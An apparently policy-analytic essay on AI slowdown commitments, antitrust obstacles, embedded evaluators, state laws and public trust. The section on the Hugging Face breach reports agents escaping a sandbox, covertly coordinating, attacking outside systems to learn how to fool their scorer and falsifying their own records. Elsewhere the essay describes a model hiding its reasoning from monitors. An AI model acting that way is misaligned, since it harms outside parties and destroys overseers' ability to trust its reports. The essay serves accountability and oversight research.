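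Whether a company would keep a conditional promise depends on what it wants most. Suppose a company values the outcome at 4 if every developer slows down, 3 if it alone races, 2 if it races along with others, and 0 if it slows down while anyone else races. It would honestly prefer that everyone slow down, but it takes a risk by going first. If p is the chance that all the others slow down, it should do so too only if

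4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p)

which means that p must be at least two-thirds. With four competitors, each 90% likely to keep its word independently of the others, the chance that all four do so is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just too low, so a company that sincerely wants to slow down, and thinks well of every competitor, races anyway.

If racing alone were worth 5 to the company instead of 3, it would race whatever the others did. It might still promise to slow down if the others did, because it would lose nothing by promising unless they agreed, and the promise might persuade some of them to slow down. So we cannot tell from the promise alone whether a company would keep it.

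Amodei's argument for a modest slowdown can be put in the same terms. He writes that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may make AI much safer. If this raised the value of slowing down alone from 0 to 1, the company would need only a 50% chance that the others would join. But a gentler slowdown may also achieve less. If it reduced the value of everyone slowing down from 4 to 3.5, the company would again need a two-thirds chance.

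A joint slowdown is easier when fewer companies have to comply and when compliance can be checked quickly. A company that could detect cheating within a week would lose little by slowing down first. Without agreed measurements, each company would have to trust that the others had slowed down inside their own data centres.

### OpenAI's pause and its measure of progress

OpenAI slowed down unilaterally in September 2026, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of its agents got round a block on internet access. By mid-November it had only recently resumed. It had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and ABC News reports that it was putting off its stock market listing for the year while it worked on safety.

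In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from November, OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It gives no figure, but a company that releases a model every month or so could easily lose one release to a pause of that length. A sacrifice of this kind does not show how OpenAI would behave with overwhelming power, for the same reasons that sunk costs do not show how a state would. It is better evidence of how the company treats accidents, although self-interest explains much of that too, just as an airline grounds its planes after a near miss to avoid a crash and lawsuits.

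If OpenAI could pause alone for weeks and remain among the leaders, competition constrains developers less than they often claim. OpenAI concludes instead that companies need shared standards so that the cautious ones are not at a disadvantage. Both can be true, since a company may keep its position after one pause but fall behind if it pauses every few months.

The statement proposes that there be limits, which can change over time, on how much smarter AI becomes than people, and that developers pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests, and it decided to publish its own progress on this measure even though competitors could learn from it.

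Perplexity measures how badly a language model is surprised by text it has not seen before. The model reads the text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. Its perplexity is

1 ÷ (the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next)

If these probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean would be 1/4 and the perplexity would be 4. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, and OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

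Perplexity changes smoothly, so a threshold could take effect before a model acquired a dangerous skill. But two companies can compare their scores only if they use the same text and allow for the different ways their models divide it into pieces. A model that had seen the text in training would also look better than it is. After initial training, developers make models much more useful by rewarding them for completing tasks, which may not lower perplexity. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became far better at hacking. Outsiders would also have to trust the company's reported result unless they could run the test themselves.

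OpenAI wants the condition for passing the first threshold to be "monitorability", meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. The proposal is more convincing because OpenAI's own models have been getting harder to monitor. *Making AI safer is not impossible*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that GPT-6 Astra can fill its written reasoning with irrelevant words while working out an answer elsewhere. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend. If OpenAI only wanted to hold back its competitors, it would more likely have chosen a test that its own models pass easily.

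OpenAI ends the statement by promising that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control in building it. It does not say what would show that control was being lost or who would decide, and it also says that it is "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. The published measurements are more useful, since competitors can at least compare them with how OpenAI's models actually behave.

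### The obstacle in competition law

An agreement to slow down might be illegal even if the leading developers trusted one another. Competition law is meant to stop companies from agreeing to produce less or innovate more slowly. In the United States, companies that do so risk criminal charges and private lawsuits for three times the damage they cause. Amodei argues that a voluntary, collective slowdown needs at least a waiver from these laws, so that courts do not treat it as collusion.

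Good intentions may be no defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on its members competing on price. The association argued that competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable and told the association to take such arguments to Congress. In 2021 the European Union fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than one that protected people, but a cautious lawyer would still find the precedent uncomfortable.

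Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption to address AI safety. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says companies that want to slow down can do so without anyone's approval. They are right about a company acting alone, as OpenAI did in September. Several companies may even pause at about the same time if each decides independently. Antitrust problems arise when they agree to pause, and a conditional promise comes close to proposing such an agreement. US regulators have taken action against companies merely for inviting competitors to collude, so saying "we will pause if you do" could itself be risky.

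Companies can do much of this legally. They may jointly ask the government for regulation, as they did in July. Courts usually treat shared safety standards more leniently than limits on output, especially if an open standards body sets the standards and companies can still compete. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption limited to safety, with a regulator watching for price-fixing.

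All these routes require some government cooperation, and in September Trump rejected slowing down, saying only China would gain. The law is therefore a real obstacle to a joint slowdown, but it hardly excuses a company that has not taken the safety measures it could take alone.

### Marketing, incumbents and the case for taking the warnings seriously

In June the critic Gary Marcus called the talk of slowing down "pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm public hostility to AI before the companies sold shares. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just taken the first formal steps towards going public. Others think warnings that AI might destroy the world work as advertising, because they make the product sound powerful enough to help a business. Activists from the Stop AI movement, who want much more restraint than the companies offer, dismiss the commitments as empty words.

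OpenAI's decisions to delay its flotation and cancel a product launch are hard to reconcile with the view that AI companies' warnings are marketing. The warnings have also grown along with the incidents. By September, AI systems from several developers had attacked outside companies' computers, which is unlikely to attract customers. Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's models safe, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than one in ten, which probably doesn't help Anthropic's marketing either. But a company can believe its warnings and also profit from them, so even a sincere company may not act on them when doing so becomes expensive.

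Sacks makes a different charge, that Anthropic is "fear-mongering" to obtain rules that would keep out competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued something similar. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asks why a few dominant firms in Silicon Valley should define safety standards for the world. Large companies can indeed afford compliance departments that small ones cannot. A general slowdown would also tend to help the leading companies stay ahead.

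How true this is depends on the rule. A limit that applied only above a very high level of capability would bind OpenAI and Anthropic first and let Cohere and others catch up to that level. A costly licence for every developer would do the opposite. Amodei's speed limit is in between, because it would restrain the leaders most but also stop a newcomer from overtaking them with a sudden advance. Smaller companies would have more reason to trust the proposal if the leaders did not set the thresholds and if the rules exempted models well below the frontier.

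## Independent checks, legal duties and public trust

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI told the public that it had strengthened its safeguards. But Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that outsiders cannot completely trust AI companies' own accounts of how safe their models are (Gioino 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). An independent evaluator can help because it might contradict the company. In this section, "developer" means a company, and the main audience for its assurances is the public.

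The value of an outside check depends on how often the evaluator would pass a developer that deserved to fail. Suppose people think a developer's safeguards are as likely to be bad as good. If an evaluator passes all good safeguards and 20% of bad ones, a pass should raise people's confidence that the safeguards are good from 50% to 83%. If the evaluator still passes all good ones but also passes 80% of bad ones, because it sees too little or fears losing its next contract, a pass should raise that confidence to only 56%.

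### What an evaluator needs

Outside evaluators need access to more than the finished model. Until recently, they usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only its developer is using it. The extent of the damage also depends on the developer's monitors and procedures, which evaluators don't see if they have only the model.

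The evaluator also has to be able to report bad news without losing money or future work. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. The auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the payment method alone mattered. Chimney emissions are also much easier to measure than an AI model's tendencies.

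Evaluators also need the freedom to publish. If a developer can remove whatever it likes from a report, readers cannot tell whether a favorable report is complete or censored. Giving evaluators the right to say that something was removed, and whether the removal affected the conclusions, solves part of this problem without revealing the removed material.

Even an evaluator with all of this may be unable to change anything. In an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology called for rules that oblige companies to fix the faults testers find. She fears that without such rules, an evaluation could become a "checkbox exercise".

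### What OpenAI disclosed about the breach

The breach happened during a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. Some of the problems in the test were impossible to solve. The agents were not allowed to contact one another or reach the internet, but they could download software packages from a shared internal store. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report.

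| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | They left notes for one another in the package store, and some reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
| Late June | They took administrator control of the store | An alert led staff to the agents' message board, but they decided the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Their heavy use made the store crash | OpenAI took the store offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed testing |
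| 8–13 July | They built a new message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not realise that an attack was under way |
| 19–21 July | – | OpenAI followed up an alert, traced the attack to its own agents and told the public |

The report is fairly candid. It shows that OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack and that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer, not yet knowing that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

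### What METR and Redwood found

OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

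According to OpenAI's account of the break-in, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. More worryingly, Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any problem without solving it. But they believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and reject answers they had got by cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

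The agents also researched how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries they had faked, all as small experiments. This matters for assurances because investigators rely on such records to find out what AI systems have done.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a much larger set. They then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They concluded from this that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. Other investigators could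 use the same method to check whether a company has held back records.

### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of which covered the company's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent another breach. The investigators also did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but has to rely on OpenAI's word that it has fixed the problem.

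The investigators could not run the model that led the attack because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation should be able to run every model involved and recreate the situation, and should also search the training data for similar behaviour.

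The material was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

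The investigators also disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. So refusing a fee does not make an evaluator fully independent if the company can refuse to invite it back. A law guaranteeing access after a serious incident would remove much of this pressure.

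### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei promised to let evaluators into Anthropic with lasting access similar to an employee's, including offices, badges and company laptops. ABC News reported that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of November, both companies had let evaluators in, but on very different terms.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What they can publish |
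|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, to test the system that monitors agents | A broad summary, without saying what OpenAI removed |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Its findings, with redactions that it can challenge in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, records and employees | Two reports, including an explanation of what it could not assess |

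In the summer exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators had not verified the repairs, so the public has evidence that the monitoring system was flawed in July, but not that it works now.

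Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Earlier in 2026, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR needed the participating companies' approval to disclose any non-public information. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs permission to publish.

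METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what these terms mean in practice. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. That is an improvement, but they still cannot check the reasoning.

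The assessment also let an outsider compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private, where it said it was plausible that it had passed that mark. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement sounded more reassuring than the evidence justified, though it was not false. Few outsiders could have discovered this without seeing the private report.

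On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to find out whether models try to undermine their developer's control. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to an independent check, though it may make the models safer.

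Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve individual assessors and choose which employees they meet. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with other employees who contact it. This rule would deter most potential whistleblowers. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, adds that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

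Apollo also needs OpenAI to confirm in writing anything Apollo learns from employees, unless Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. The right protects readers from mistaking silence for a finding of no problems.

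Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good partners but has not kept Altman's promise of employee-like access (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Judging by the published terms, he is right. The pilot may lead to more access, and OpenAI let the Hugging Face investigators return twice when they asked for better data, though nobody outside the company could have forced it to.

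### The standards body and the White House accord

In all these arrangements, the developer chose its own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* goes further and proposes that AI companies finance an independent grantmaker to fund evaluators, because the companies have often paid their evaluators for other testing and hired away their staff with better pay. As with Gujarat's central fund, a company would still pay but could not reward a lenient evaluator.

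A common standards body could also choose the evaluators. In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. The authority is private, but it can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and a government agency oversees it. Developers would be free to ignore the standards of an AI body without similar powers. The Council on Foreign Relations wants Congress to give the body legal authority to certify evaluators and enforce its rules.

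On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour and to put an internal team in charge of checking that the controls work. They also agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and there is no legal penalty for breaking it.

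Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since cited the accord when announcing their evaluators. That suggests the accord had some effect, though Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators before signing. The accord also requires little, since two such different arrangements can both satisfy it.

### How a law turns a promise into a duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it harder for a company to break its own safety promises. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework but leaves much of the content to them. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risks.

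| Law | Who checks | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly the developer, which reports to a state office; the attorney general can sue | The safety framework, a report on each new model and anonymised yearly summaries of incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A new state office; the attorney general can sue | The safety framework and the office's yearly report | $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
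| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Commission, which can test models or appoint experts to do so | A summary of the training data, while most safety documents stay confidential | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Whether a fine deters a developer depends heavily on its size. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, while a fine of 3% of that revenue would be $600 million. Suppose the developer could skip a safety test and avoid a delay that would cost it $100 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the fine were certain, but a 20% chance of a $600 million fine would, because the expected loss is $120 million.

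Enforcing a company's own promises can also encourage it to promise less. A developer that commits itself to a strict pause runs a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer commitment avoids. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision. SB 53 slightly offsets the incentive to promise less by requiring developers to publish and justify important changes.

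The Hugging Face breach also exposes gaps in SB 53 and in the EU's powers. Most kinds of incident that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the breach caused none of these. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI and the state could argue at length about whether the breach met that test. The EU's powers mainly concern models that a company has put on the European market, but the model that led the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

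In November, California sued OpenAI. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Whatever the result, a court can order a company to hand over documents and make its employees testify, which evaluators can't do. But a lawsuit takes years and begins after the damage.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If developers still release a new model every four to six weeks, each audit will cover about nine to thirteen releases. Annual audits are frequent enough to show whether a company follows its procedures, but too infrequent to stop a dangerous release.

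Two California bills deal with evaluators. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers, and a certified developer would get some protection from lawsuits. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's licence, but this would help only if the state noticed that the certifier's standards had slipped. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

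These laws mainly reassure the public and customers. They would give a rival government little reassurance, since the legislature that passed them can repeal them and they do not stop a developer from selling cyberweapons to its own country's armed forces.

### Whom the public trusts

Americans tend to distrust both AI companies and the government that would supervise them. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies' ability to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none that the government would regulate AI effectively.

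Americans seem to prefer that independent experts test AI systems. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 and asked who should test AI systems for safety before release. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies. In the same survey, 80% wanted rules for safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Gallup did not ask who should pay the experts or whether they could publish freely, so the answers show support for the idea of independent testing more than for any existing arrangement.

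By September 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations was describing mistrust of AI as at an all-time high, citing an August Pew study that found young Americans increasingly wary of AI and worried that it would take their jobs. An evaluator who confirms that a model does not deceive its developer does not address the worry about jobs, so even perfect safety audits might leave many people justifiably unhappy with AI companies.

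There is some experimental evidence that certification raises trust. In a 2023 study, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people about various uses of AI, with and without a label showing that an independent auditor had approved the system. The label increased trust and willingness to use the system, especially where more was at stake. But the participants knew little about how good the audit was, so a label from a careless auditor might have worked just as well.

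This is why it is dangerous to judge an assurance by how much trust it produces. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy and distrust the untrustworthy, not simply to trust more. Advertising can increase trust in a developer without making it any safer, while a developer that becomes safer can lose trust because good evaluators find embarrassing faults. OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 gave the public better information and more reasons to worry. Audits that worked well would raise trust in some companies and lower it in others.

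### When reassuring one audience alarms another

A promise that the United States will stay ahead may comfort voters who fear Chinese AI, but it also makes American dominance look more likely to Beijing. In an earlier example, a rival saw a 50% chance that the leader would gain a decisive advantage first and a 60% chance that it would then use that advantage to dominate, for an overall risk of 30%. If the promise raises the rival's first estimate to 70%, the overall risk rises to 42%. To bring the risk down to the 20% that the rival tolerates, an assurance would then have to cut the second estimate to about 29%, when 40% would have been enough before.

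The White House accord has a similar effect. The companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways". That promise addresses the American public's fear of a repeat of the Hugging Face incident. But foreign governments also read assurances meant for a domestic audience, and a Chinese official would notice that this one leaves the companies free to build models for deliberate hacking.

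Publishing evidence creates a different conflict, because details that help outsiders judge a developer's claims can also help competitors and attackers. The material Anthropic removed from METR's assessment might have let other researchers judge how fast AI is speeding up its own development, but it might also have shown competitors, including Chinese ones, how to go faster. A detailed account of a flaw in a monitoring system helps outsiders judge the system, but it also helps attackers, at least until the developer fixes the flaw. Developers can abuse this argument for secrecy, since almost any embarrassing fact about a model could interest a competitor. A neutral person with access to the full report, rather than the developer or the evaluator, could make the final decision on disputed redactions.

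A developer could also give the government a full report and everyone else a summary. But citizens would have to trust the government's judgement, which most of Pew's respondents were reluctant to do. Foreigners would have even less reason to trust it. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the EU and 27% for China. An American standards body would therefore face distrust abroad, however good its tests were.

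Elon Musk has suggested that the leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. A Chinese company would have no reason to flatter OpenAI, so its approval would mean more in Beijing than METR's. But it might have a commercial reason to exaggerate faults, and it would learn much about what the model could do. American voters might regard the arrangement as giving secrets to an adversary. The companies could begin with a narrow test whose results both sides want to know, such as whether a model will help terrorists make a biological weapon. Each company could run the test on its own computers while the other watched.
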